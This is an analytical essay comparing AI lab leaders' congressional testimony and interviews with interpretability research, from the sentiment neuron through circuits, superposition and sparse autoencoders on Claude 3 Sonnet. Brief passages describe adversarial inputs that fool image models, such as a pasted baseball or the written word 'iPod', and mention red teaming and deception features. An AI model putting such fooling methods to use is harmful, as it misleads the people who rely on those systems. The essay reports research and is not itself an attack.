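Opening statements to the US Congress are a fairly good basis for comparison, because witnesses prepare them for similar audiences and choose what to include. Brockman submitted his *Statement of Greg Brockman* to a Senate subcommittee in November 2016 and his *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* to two House subcommittees in June 2018. Clark submitted the *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018) to another House subcommittee in April 2018, when he was OpenAI's strategy and communications director. He was not yet a lab leader, but he later cofounded Anthropic. Altman wrote his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) for a subcommittee hearing that May. Amodei addressed the same subcommittee in July, and his spoken opening is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

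| Statement | On understanding or explaining models | On control |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman, November 2016 | Nothing | Developers should consider safety "as early as possible" |
| Clark, April 2018 | Two passages: safety research should keep systems "predictable and interpretable", and AI makes mistakes that "seem alien to its human developers" | Systems should act "in line with the intentions of their operators" |
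| Brockman, June 2018 | One word, "transparency", in a list of problems with existing AI | "No one knows for sure" how hard it will be to make very advanced AI follow its operators' values |
| Altman, May 2023 | Nothing on interpretability | OpenAI tests its models, releases them gradually and watches for misuse |
| Amodei, July 2023 | A definition of interpretability, as a science of "trying to understand" why AI behaves as it does | Anthropic develops techniques to make AI "safer and more controllable" |

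These statements don't move steadily from confidence towards admitting ignorance. Clark said at least as much about understanding in 2018 as Altman did in 2023. He wrote that the aim of AI safety research was for more powerful systems to "continue to be predictable and interpretable", and "continue" implies that the systems of 2018 already were. Yet soon afterwards he wrote that the flaws of the new systems "continue to befuddle and challenge researchers". He may have meant that the systems were predictable most of the time, or he may not have chosen the word "continue" carefully in the first statement.

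Brockman frankly admitted ignorance in his 2018 testimony, but the admission concerned control. He wrote that some people thought it would be easy to make artificial general intelligence act on its operators' values, while others thought it would be "unimaginably difficult". The safety research he described was also about control. In one technique, called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Debate is meant to let people supervise a system too complex for them to check directly, without having to look inside it.

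Altman did explain to senators how OpenAI's models work, in the sense of what training had taught them to do. He called them "large-scale statistical prediction machines" and compared them to auto-complete on a phone. He admitted that OpenAI couldn't anticipate every failure, largely, he said, because the systems are "human-directed" and try to follow users' instructions. In 2021, by contrast, Sutskever had told Kahn that mistakes were hard to analyse because nobody understood the networks. Altman based his case for GPT-4's safety on its behaviour. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving the model, with help from outside experts who deliberately tried to make it behave badly, a practice called red teaming. He reported that it refused requests for forbidden content more than 99% of the time.

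Amodei came closest to telling Congress that models' inner workings were still a problem when he defined one area of research as the science of "trying to understand" them. The word "trying" suggests that the research had not yet succeeded. But he gave this definition in a list of Anthropic's research, not as a warning, and he focused his opening remarks on the danger that AI would help people misuse biology.

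Brockman's silence in 2016 about how well neural networks were understood is weak evidence of what he believed. His statement was mainly about research funding, public contests and cooperation between companies and government, so he could have thought the networks completely mysterious without having any reason to say so there. Five statements are also too few to reveal a gradual trend. But if the labs had once assured Congress that they understood their models and later taken that back, the assurance should appear in the early statements, and the closest they come is Clark's "continue".

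### What lawmakers asked

Lawmakers mostly didn't press the witnesses on the subject, but it did come up in 2016 at the Senate's first hearing on AI. The Register's report on the hearing, *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness*, described current systems as black boxes whose decision-making was "opaque to human beings". That phrase is unattributed, but the report introduces the next quotation as something Eric Horvitz of Microsoft "added", so he is the most likely source. Brockman was on the same panel, but it would be wrong to attribute the phrase to him.

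No House member at the June 2018 hearing asked whether anyone understood neural networks, according to the official record, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Barbara Comstock, the chair, wondered whether people might one day "lose control over machines of our own creation". Others asked about jobs, foreign competition, ethics and the electricity grid. Only Tim Persons, chief scientist of Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, brought up explainability. He thought the government could help people trust AI systems by supporting research to make them more explainable. He also said he had learned from OpenAI that these systems often produce surprising results, which was why they needed safe places for testing.

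Brockman came closest to the subject when a congressman asked him about crime. He said researchers could print a patch that caused an image-recognition system to misidentify the object it was stuck on, and that someone could put one on a stop sign so that a self-driving car would misidentify the sign. He presented this as a security problem for researchers to solve. The patch is also a good example of how a system's makers can't predict its response to an input nobody has tried.

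Senators had several chances to ask at the hearing of May 2023. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a cloned version of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. According to the rush transcript that Hendrix published as *Transcript* (2023), Blumenthal had asked ChatGPT why it picked the themes in those remarks. It replied that he had a strong record on consumer protection and civil rights, and he told Altman that this "apparent reasoning is pretty impressive". No one asked whether the explanation was true.

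Later in the hearing, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry, told the senators that current systems are not transparent and that "even their makers don't entirely understand how they work". Altman was sitting next to him, and no senator asked whether he agreed. Christina Montgomery of IBM called for "transparency and explainability in AI". When Senator John Kennedy asked what she meant by transparency, she talked about disclosing a model's training data and performance, and nobody asked her what explainability meant.

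Altman came closest to the subject when Senator Josh Hawley asked if he would support a six-month pause in AI development. Altman said he expected that OpenAI would at some point "find something that we don't understand" and need to pause, "but we don't see that yet". When Hawley followed up, Altman explained that he meant OpenAI had seen nothing worrying enough to stop it from training its next model. He was talking about danger, so the remark is poor evidence for what he thought about the inner workings of GPT-4. Taken literally, it would mean that OpenAI had not yet found anything it didn't understand, which would contradict what he said in Geneva a year later. In the rush transcript, his answer appears under Hawley's name, and Hendrix tells readers to check quotations against the video.

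Altman was more definite about control. He told Blumenthal that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", and one that people have "a great deal of control over". When he later called AI an "alien intelligence" in Geneva, he was again warning people not to think of a model as a person, but he left out the assurance about control.

After the hearing, Kennedy asked in writing for a list of tests that a model must pass before release. In *Questions for the Record* (2023), Altman replied that OpenAI was constantly refining its process. The company sometimes set numerical targets, such as a percentage of refusals, and at other times judged whether its "understanding of risk" had "converged" to a reasonably stable point. "Understanding" here means knowing what could go wrong, which OpenAI learned from red teaming and outside experts. Altman's answers to Kennedy, Thom Tillis and Dick Durbin don't discuss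 what happens inside a model, though none of the three had asked about it.

Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the lawmakers were largely friendly and deferential, and that the hearing was about winning the AI race against China. Altman stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow down American AI. Two years earlier, he had told senators that government intervention would be "critical" and had recommended a new agency to license the most capable models. His emphasis had clearly changed, although even in 2023 he told Senator Peter Welch that such an agency might slow American industry and let China get ahead. But this change was about regulation, and it does not show that he changed his mind about whether anyone understands the models.

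### The same speakers over time

Following one person at a time avoids comparing Brockman with Amodei, but most of these speakers talked about different things on different dates, so their earlier and later claims are also hard to compare. The table includes Hinton, who was never a lab leader, because his views changed more publicly than anyone else's.

| Speaker | Earlier statement | What it concerns | Later statement | What it concerns |
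|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman | 2018: how to make AI do what people intend is an open question | Control | 2019: the black box is a "myth", and the hope is to learn why systems decide as they do | Giving reasons, perhaps tracing the mechanism |
| Sutskever | 2019: explainability is "an incredibly important question" | Giving reasons and tracing the mechanism | 2021: "we don't understand how these neural networks work" | Tracing the mechanism and predicting new cases |
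| Altman | 2015: superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity | Control | 2026: no one fully understands "the consequences" of very capable AI | Effects on the world, so none of the six |
| Amodei | 2023: interpretability is a science of "trying to understand" | Tracing the mechanism | 2026: keeping control depends partly on "how well we can look inside" | Control, by way of the mechanism |
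| Hassabis | 2018: a good player can almost feel what AlphaZero is doing | Predicting new cases | 2026: developers should study AI's limitations, capabilities and risks | Predicting overall performance, and control |
| Hinton | 2018: regulators should not demand explanations from AI | Giving reasons | Since 2023: people may lose control of AI that is smarter than they are | Control |
| Musk | 2014: building AI is like "summoning the demon" | Control | 2023: signed a letter warning that even the creators of powerful AI can't understand it | Several, including control |

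In most rows, the topic changes along with the date. Neither Altman's 2015 statement nor his 2026 one is about what happens inside a model, so they don't show that he came to believe he understood less than he had thought. His 2024 remark in Geneva that "we certainly have not solved interpretability" is about what happens inside a model, but it doesn't contradict any earlier claim of success.

Sutskever's two statements come closest to being directly comparable. In 2019 he thought the question important and expected progress, and in 2021 he said the networks were not understood. A researcher could easily hold both views at once. Amodei's statements also share a subject, and they become more forceful between his Senate appearance and his 2025 essay. But he had only a few minutes in the Senate and wanted to talk about biological weapons, while the essay was about interpretability and could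 be as long as he liked.

Hassabis first described how it felt to study AlphaZero's games and later advised the whole AI industry. The later remark sounds more cautious, but he had never claimed to know how AlphaZero chose its moves.

### Musk's warnings about control

Elon Musk belongs in the comparison as a founder of OpenAI. Brockman told the Senate in 2016 that Musk and Altman co-chaired it. Politicians have probably heard Musk's warnings more often than those of any other lab leader, but his best-known warnings are not about whether people understand neural networks.

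At the 2016 hearing, according to The Register, the committee asked the panel about long-term risks and referred to Musk's line about "summoning the demon". In the stories Musk had in mind, the summoner wrongly believes he can control the demon. Two years later Comstock quoted Musk as calling AI a "fundamental risk" to human civilisation and a far greater danger than North Korea. She combined two statements from the summer of 2017, one from a talk to state governors and one from a Twitter post. Both are about how much damage AI could do. Someone who fully understood a very capable system might still be unable to stop another person from using it to cause that damage.

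The main exception is the claim in the open letter of March 2023 that labs were building minds that "not even their creators" could understand. Musk only signed the letter. When it came up in the Senate that May, Hawley described it as a call by about a thousand technology leaders, including Musk, for a six-month moratorium on any further AI development. Marcus, who had also signed, corrected him, saying that the pause would apply only to systems such as a future GPT-5. They and Altman then discussed whether a pause was wise, but nobody mentioned the claim about creators not understanding their systems.

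### How the Geneva answer became a headline

Press coverage has made some of the shift look larger than it was. In the clearest example, Altman said in Geneva that "we certainly have not solved interpretability", and the Inquirer's technology site ran the headline "Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn't understand how AI works".

The headline's phrase "how AI works" covers much more than Altman had conceded. OpenAI knows how it trained its models, can measure how often they refuse a harmful request, and can explain how a network turns one set of numbers into another. But it can't follow most of the computation and say why it produces a particular answer. A headline writer had to translate "interpretability" for readers who might not know the word, but "OpenAI still can't trace how its models reach their answers" would have been nearly as short and much more accurate.

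The headline also made the problem sound specific to OpenAI, although no other lab had solved interpretability either. Altman had answered a direct question directly, but "admits" suggests that he accidentally revealed something the company would rather hide. He went on to argue that OpenAI had other ways of knowing its models were safe, and the article left out much of that argument.

Other journalists emphasized different parts of the same interview. SecurityWeek's headline was about Altman sidestepping questions on OpenAI's governance and on the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had complained that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers. The headline did not mention interpretability.

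Short versions like these can make speakers seem to contradict each other when they didn't disagree. In the short versions, OpenAI founder Greg Brockman said in 2019 that the black box was a myth, and chief executive Sam Altman "admitted" in 2024 that the company didn't know how AI works. In full, Brockman hoped that people could come to understand why a system makes its decisions, and Altman said they hadn't yet done so. Both could have been describing the same slow research programme, five years apart.

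### Changed minds, new leaders or new questions

There are still more admissions of ignorance after 2021 than before, and some are blunter. Headlines alone can't explain this change, because full transcripts and signed essays show it too. The leaders may have changed their minds, different people may have come to lead the labs, or reporters may have started to ask.

The best evidence of a changed mind comes from Hinton. When he left Google in May 2023, he said he no longer believed that AI smarter than people was decades away. He changed his mind about how soon the danger would arrive, but his view of explanations seems not to have changed since 2018.

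Some evidence suggests that Altman didn't change his mind. In Geneva, Thompson recalled that Altman had worried aloud about the lack of understanding in 2023, the same year he sent the Senate a statement that didn't mention it. If Thompson remembered correctly, the occasion was different, not Altman's view. The only source is the interviewer's memory, but Altman didn't dispute it when Thompson brought it up.

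The arrival of new leaders explains more of the change. When Brockman told senators about AI safety research in 2016, he cited the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and its lead author, Dario Amodei, appeared only in a footnote. Amodei was in the footnotes again in 2018, for a study of how fast the computing power used in AI was growing. By July 2023 he was testifying to the Senate himself, as the head of a company he had cofounded. Clark, who had brought up interpretability in 2018 as a communications director, was another cofounder. Lab leaders as a group therefore began to talk more about looking inside models partly because people who already cared about it had become lab leaders.

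Without Amodei, nobody on the list calls the lack of understanding unprecedented or sets a date for ending it. But the admissions by Sutskever in 2021, Pichai in April 2023 and Altman in 2024 remain, and all three men already held senior posts at their companies in 2019. A change of leadership therefore explains the strongest language better than it explains the admissions.

All three admissions also came in interviews with journalists. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made lab leaders interesting to television programmes and general newspapers, whose reporters had good reason to start with the most basic question. Hardly anyone in Congress asked it, and witnesses there volunteered little on the subject in 2018 and not much more in 2023.

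Brockman's June 2018 appearances allow a closer comparison, because the speaker and the month are the same. In testimony to Congress he gave the subject one word, "transparency", but he answered at greater length when VentureBeat's interviewer raised the black-box problem. Reporters' questions don't fully explain the change, however, because Brockman's answer was mainly about control, whereas Altman, asked a similar question six years later, conceded the point at once. Thompson's question to Altman was narrower and harder to avoid, and Altman may be a more direct speaker. Reporters' questions also can't explain Amodei's 2025 essay, whose subject he chose himself.

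The increase in admissions probably comes mostly from new questions, and their sharper tone mostly from new leaders. There is little sign that any lab leader once believed people understood these models and later stopped believing it. Casado, an investor, told a Senate forum in 2023 that the black-box problem was solved, then conceded within a year that this wasn't true. None of the seven people in the table has publicly reversed a claim in this way.

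## What research could show between 2016 and 2022

We can check Brockman's "myth" and Sutskever's "we don't understand" against what researchers could see inside a neural network when each man spoke. OpenAI staff produced most of the relevant results. Sutskever co-authored the first paper and is thanked in two of the later ones, so he knew at least part of this research well.

### The sentiment neuron

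In April 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever's *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* described a language model trained only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model had a single layer of 4,096 units and, according to Wolfram's *Sentiment Language Model Trained on Amazon Product Review Data*, about 86 million parameters, tiny by today's standards.

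The researchers then built a classifier on the model's units to judge whether film reviews were favourable. They found that it relied on surprisingly few units, and that one unit could distinguish favourable reviews from unfavourable ones almost by itself. A classifier that used only this unit was right 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for one that used all 4,096 units.

They also tested whether the unit affected what the model wrote. Holding it at a positive value produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", while a negative value produced complaints about missing barcodes and broken products. Some of the negative reviews still contained praise, perhaps because five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one in the training data.

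Radford and colleagues called it "an open question" why the model had formed such a clean unit. They suggested that knowing a reviewer's mood helps predict what the reviewer will write next. That is plausible, but it would not explain why the model stored the information in a single unit. They also didn't trace how the model computed the mood from a string of letters.

A year later Clark told Congress that safety research should keep AI systems "predictable and interpretable". The sentiment neuron, one readable unit among thousands, is weak evidence that they already were. Brockman was more restrained when VentureBeat asked him about black boxes in June 2018. The published interview doesn't mention the sentiment neuron, which he could have cited as an example of OpenAI looking inside one. Researchers kept looking for single meaningful neurons and later used AI to automate the search.

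### The activation atlas and Brockman's "myth"

By the time Brockman called the black box a myth in 2019, OpenAI and Google had published a more ambitious result. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier that had won a leading competition in 2014. The researchers gave the model a million photographs and recorded how strongly the neurons in one layer responded to a random patch of each. A program arranged the million records on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and the researchers divided the map into squares. For each square, they generated a picture that would produce roughly the average of the responses recorded there.

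The result looks like a map of what the layer can detect, with regions for fur, water, printed text and fruit. It also gives some idea of how the network recognises things. In a middle layer, for example, the patterns that contribute to the label "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water.

The atlas helped the researchers predict the network's mistakes. They noticed that one detector seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball, so they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale. The network labelled it a great white shark. When they tested patches of this kind on 1,000 photographs at a time, the network switched to the predicted wrong label about two times in five.

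People found a strange fault by studying the network's internals before any test had revealed it, which is evidence against the idea that nobody can learn anything by looking inside. But the predictions failed more often than they succeeded, and the researchers had tried them on only one model. The atlas also doesn't show how patterns in one layer combine to produce those in the next, and the researchers said it was hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different models. In Google's announcement, Carter (2019) wrote that how a network does its task "can sometimes remain a bit of a mystery".

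OpenAI's best-known new model in 2019 was GPT-2, which produced text. The atlas depends on turning neurons' responses into pictures that a person can recognise, and there is no obvious equivalent for a language model. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues hoped that someone would develop similar techniques for other kinds of model. The sentiment neuron did come from a language model, but GPT-2 had a different design, and its largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, was about 17 times the size of that model. OpenAI first published descriptions of GPT-2's individual neurons, generated with GPT-4, in May 2023 (Willison, 2023).

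Brockman's use of "myth" was therefore defensible if he meant that neural networks aren't inherently opaque, but not as a description of what OpenAI knew about its newest model. Sutskever was more careful at the same event. VentureBeat reported that he expected such tools to be applied to language models in the "longer-term", which implies that OpenAI couldn't yet do this in any useful way.

The atlas survived as a supporting tool, and Carter made new ones two years later for OpenAI's study of the image model CLIP.

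### How a network detects a curve

An atlas shows what a layer responds to but not how the network computes the response. Chris Olah, who had contributed to the atlas, wanted to work out the computation by reading the network's weights. He and five colleagues at OpenAI set out this approach in March 2020 in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). *Zoom In* proposed that networks contain understandable features, and that the weights joining these features form "circuits", small pieces of the network that carry out recognisable calculations.

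Their most thorough example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves. Each neuron responds to curves facing in a particular direction, and together the family covers the full circle. The calculation can be followed from the pixels upwards:

1. Neurons in the first layer respond to edges, where light meets dark at a particular angle.
2. Neurons in the next few layers combine edges into lines and simple curves.
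3. A curve detector looks at the simple curves in a five-by-five grid of positions. Its weights for simple curves facing the same way are positive along a curved path through the grid, and close to zero or slightly negative elsewhere. Its weights for curves facing the opposite way are negative. The total is therefore high only where short pieces of curve line up to form a longer one.
4. Neurons in the next layer use the curve detectors to recognise circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

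The best evidence for this account came from rebuilding the circuit. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, using only their understanding of how the detectors worked. Its neurons responded to curves of different sizes and directions much as the trained ones did. This is a demanding test because a misunderstanding of the calculation would probably have produced neurons that behaved differently.

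Even so, the circuit doesn't reach the network's final answer. The researchers had found other pieces further along, such as a neuron that detects cars by responding to wheels below windows, but they had not joined them into a full account of why a particular photograph gets its label. They also had not explained many small weights leading into the curve detectors. The detectors also respond to short lines sticking out from a curve like the teeth of a comb, and the researchers had several possible explanations but didn't favour any of them.

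The work was also slow. The team expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. The layer they studied most closely has ten curve detectors, and InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons in total, according to Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Thread*. Comparing those two numbers somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the team found that the basic job of a family of neurons was often clear at a glance, and only the checking took months.

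Olah and colleagues came closest at the time to supplying evidence for Brockman's view. They contrasted their findings with the usual picture of a neural network as a black box and were "surprised how approachable the network is on this scale". Olah had begun reading weights in 2018, so Brockman may have heard about promising results before they were published. But the team wrote that it had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model", and Brockman's remark included no such qualification.

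### Why some neurons are hard to read

The same research also revealed an obstacle. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers checked whether these shared a visual detail, such as headlights that resemble a cat's eyes, and concluded that they didn't. They called such neurons "polysemantic", which means having several meanings.

A network might form neurons like this to save space. Suppose it has only two neurons to represent cats, dogs and cars. It can use the first neuron for cats, the second for dogs, and both together for cars. A later neuron can then detect cars by adding the two outputs, subtracting 1, and treating anything below zero as zero.

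| What is in the picture | First neuron | Second neuron | Car detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A dog | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A car | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A cat and a dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The arrangement works unless a cat and a dog appear together, in which case the network wrongly detects a car. If that seldom happens, using fewer neurons may be worth the mistakes. But a person who sees the first neuron output 1 has to check the second to tell whether the picture contains a cat or a car, and a real layer has hundreds or thousands of neurons to check.

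The weights become harder to read as well. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 5 × 5 = 25 possible relationships. Perhaps only one of them matters, but it is impossible to tell which from the weight alone. Adding a third such neuron makes 125 possible chains.

Olah and colleagues found that one layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects only cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature across several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition. It suggested that a network could contain understandable features and still be very hard to understand one neuron at a time.

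### The CLIP neurons and Sutskever's admission

In March 2021, OpenAI published a study of CLIP, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues). The study found neurons that responded to the same idea in several forms. One responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" (2021) focused on a mid-sized version of CLIP. The researchers examined 50 of the roughly 2,560 neurons in one late layer and judged 38 interpretable. Another nine had several meanings that could each be described, and three made no sense to them. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons in that layer could be anywhere from about 64% to 88%. A person also had to decide what counted as interpretable, mainly by looking at the pictures and words that activated each neuron most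 strongly.

Some of CLIP's neurons responded both to objects and to their written names, which explained why a label such as "$$$" on a dog could fool the model. When the researchers wrote "iPod" over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. They also found a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, a fault that could affect the model's behaviour in ways nobody had thought to test.

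Much about CLIP was still unexplained. It could often identify a photograph as coming from San Francisco, but the researchers couldn't find a San Francisco neuron or a simple combination of neurons that accounted for this. Their method for generating pictures worked poorly on the largest CLIP models, and they didn't know why. That was a bad sign, because the field needed tools that would still work as models grew.

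Sutskever's admission appeared in Kahn's report on this research, and it fits the findings, since the study had just shown how much people could learn about CLIP's mistakes by looking inside the model. In Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021), published the same day, he said that "knowing how those systems work" could help researchers find and correct biases.

Goh sounded more hopeful, telling Axios it might turn out that such systems "aren't as much of a black box as we thought". But he was talking about the neurons his team had been able to read, while Sutskever was talking about neural networks in general. Knowing what a neuron responds to also doesn't explain how the network computes that response or what later layers do with it.

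Since Brockman's remark, researchers had gained better evidence that parts of a network were readable. They had traced a circuit through a network's weights and found readable neurons in a more capable model. But OpenAI's models had grown faster than its ability to read them. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and the company had published nothing about GPT-3's inner workings comparable to the work on curves. Someone who followed the research closely could reasonably have become more optimistic about the science and more worried that understanding was falling behind the models.

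OpenAI's announcement was closer to Sutskever's view than to Goh's. OpenAI wrote that its investigations "only scratch the surface in understanding CLIP's behavior" and that it was still deciding whether and how to release large versions of the model.

In 2025, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* reported that each neuron corresponded to several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars. It measured a neuron's effect on the output through later parts of the network, while the 2021 study had looked mainly at what activated the neuron most strongly. A neuron that seems to have one meaning when it is most active may therefore have several functions.

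### Induction heads and superposition

Olah left OpenAI and cofounded Anthropic in 2021. His team there turned from image classifiers to transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-2 and almost every chatbot since. The team writes in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where it collects its papers, that this work "builds heavily on" the earlier research into circuits. The team started with very small models.

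The clearest early success of interpretability research was the discovery of the induction head, a mechanism that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. It is a type of attention head, a component of a transformer that carries information from earlier words to the current one. Suppose a story mentions "Dr Okafor", and some pages later the model must predict the word after another "Dr". In one layer, an attention head attaches to each word a record of the word before it, so "Okafor" carries the information that it followed "Dr". In a later layer, the induction head uses that record to find "Okafor" and makes the model more likely to write it next. The mechanism can work even if the name never appeared in training.

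In March 2022 Anthropic's researchers reported on induction heads in 34 language models, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. Early in training, the models suddenly became better at using earlier text to predict what came next, and induction heads formed at about the same time. In small models built only from attention layers, switching off these heads removed much of the ability. In the large models the evidence was mostly that the two changes coincided, so the researchers couldn't be sure that induction heads were responsible for most of the ability. Induction heads have since become a standard example of a mechanism found inside a language model.

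That September the team studied superposition in toy networks small enough to understand completely. In one experiment, a network had to store five features using only two numbers. When all five features were usually present, it stored only the two most important. When each feature was rare, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon so that they interfered with each other as little as possible. The cat, dog and car example involves the same tradeoff, in which storing more features causes some confusion between them.

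The experiment showed that superposition can happen and when it is useful. It couldn't show how much superposition there was in a commercial model, because nobody knew the full list of features in advance. The idea led researchers to try sparse autoencoders to separate the mixed features. By late 2026, however, some researchers doubted that superposition made most neurons unreadable.

Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that interpretability was a science of "trying to understand", which was a fair description of his own company's results. Anthropic could explain a simple mechanism in small language models and had a plausible theory of why bigger ones were hard to interpret, but it couldn't yet explain why its chatbot gave a particular answer.

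## What research has shown since 2023

By the end of 2022, researchers could trace a simple mechanism inside a small language model. In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to interpret language models on a larger scale. OpenAI had GPT-4 describe each neuron. Anthropic assumed that most neurons responded to too many unrelated things to describe clearly, so it trained a second network to find units that were easier to describe.

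### GPT-4 describes GPT-2's neurons

On 9 May 2023, OpenAI published a study of the 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. For each neuron, the researchers showed GPT-4 passages of text and how strongly the neuron had responded to each word, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to detect. They then gave GPT-4 only the description and some text, and had it guess the neuron's response to each word. A description scored close to 1 if the guesses closely matched the real responses.

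In an OpenAI project to describe neurons, just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had a description that scored 0.8 or more. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

A low score could mean that the neuron had no single meaning, that GPT-4 had described it badly, or that GPT-4 had guessed badly from a good description. Descriptions written by people also scored poorly, so bad descriptions from GPT-4 were probably not the main cause of the low scores.

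A week later, Altman testified to the Senate without mentioning his company's results. They supported Gary Marcus's statement at the same hearing that even the makers of these systems don't entirely understand them.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Anthropic's method builds on superposition, the idea that a layer stores more features than it has neurons. It treats the layer's activity at any moment as the sum of a few active features, each of which adds its own fixed pattern across the neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to work out the patterns without anyone telling it what the features are. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, set theirs up like this:

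1. The researchers run the language model on a great deal of text and record one layer's activity at each word. Each record, *x*, is a list with one number per neuron.
2. An encoder converts *x* into a longer list, *f*, with one number for each candidate feature. It replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or on to some degree.
3. A decoder stores one pattern of neuron activity for each candidate feature. It multiplies each pattern by that feature's number in *f* and adds up the results to produce a copy of the original activity, *x̂*.
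4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first part adds up the squared differences between the original and the copy. The second part penalizes the total strength of the active features, weighted by λ, which the researchers choose. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could make a good copy by using a little of every pattern, and its features would mean nothing. The patterns must all have length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the patterns longer and the numbers in *f* smaller. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) cites a 2011 paper that used the same penalty on images.

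The earlier two-neuron network represents a cat as (1, 0), a dog as (0, 1) and a car as (1, 1). Suppose an autoencoder has three patterns, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), with λ set to 0.1, and receives the activity (1, 1) as input.

| Features it could use | Copy it produces | Squared error | Total strength | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Cat at 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
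| Cat at 1 and dog at 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Car at 1.41 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.41 | 0.14 |

Two of the options reproduce the activity perfectly, but the car option has a lower loss because it uses only one feature. In practice, the patterns start out random, and training produces the car pattern because cars are common enough that giving them their own pattern lowers the average loss.

The autoencoder finds a compact description of the network's activity, which may not match the units the network uses. If cats and dogs usually appeared together in the training pictures, the autoencoder would learn one pattern for the pair, even if the network represented them separately. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models really consist of features or features are just a convenient description.

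### The one-layer model and the claim of November 2023

Anthropic published "Towards Monosemanticity" in October 2023. Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They trained autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion samples of the model's activity and focused on one with 4,096 features.

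One feature responded to Hebrew text. Its correlation with the most similar neuron was only 0.1, where 1 would mean the two always rose and fell together, so examining the neurons one at a time would not have revealed a Hebrew detector. When the researchers held a feature at a high value, the model wrote text of the matching kind. They also trained an autoencoder on a copy of the model with its weights shuffled, and most of the features it found, apart from those for single words, made little sense. The readable features therefore seem to depend on what the model had learned, not only on regularities in the text.

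One of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons on a scale from 0 to 14, without knowing which were which. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't guess what the neuron represented. He looked at weak activity as well as strong, because many neurons seem to have a single meaning only when they are highly active. Relying on a single rater who helped to write the paper is not ideal, but the gap is very large, and Claude also predicted the behaviour of features better than that of neurons.

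The researchers then replaced the layer's activity with the autoencoder's copy to measure how much of the layer the features captured. The model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. With an autoencoder of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. The researchers told readers to take these figures with "a significant grain of salt", since each further gain might need more features than the last.

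There is also no obvious total number of features to find. The smallest autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as letters and digits. The one with 4,096 features had three, and a larger one had many more. These results complicate an "ambitious dream" described in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which reported similar work done independently. The dream was to list all of a model's features and so guarantee that the model would never do something dangerous, such as deceive people.

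A month after the one-layer study, Andreessen Horowitz told President Biden that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. The firm may have been relying on *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, Anthropic's announcement of the study. The announcement optimistically described the next obstacle as "engineering rather than science", which a hurried reader might have taken to mean that the hard part was over. But the engineering remained to be done, and the study had looked at one block of neurons in a model far too small to hold a conversation.

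### Claude 3 Sonnet and Altman's answer in Geneva

On 21 May 2024, Anthropic published a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that its customers were using. The researchers trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activity from roughly halfway through the model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English text, Japanese text and photographs. When the researchers held that feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude identified itself as the bridge. Other features responded to security flaws in computer code, to flattery and to deception. The researchers warned that a deception feature doesn't show that a model deceives people, since a model needs some way of representing lies to process a story that contains them.

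The method missed many of the model's features. Claude could name every borough of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest autoencoder. They estimated that finding all of the model's features this way would take far more computing power than training the model had.
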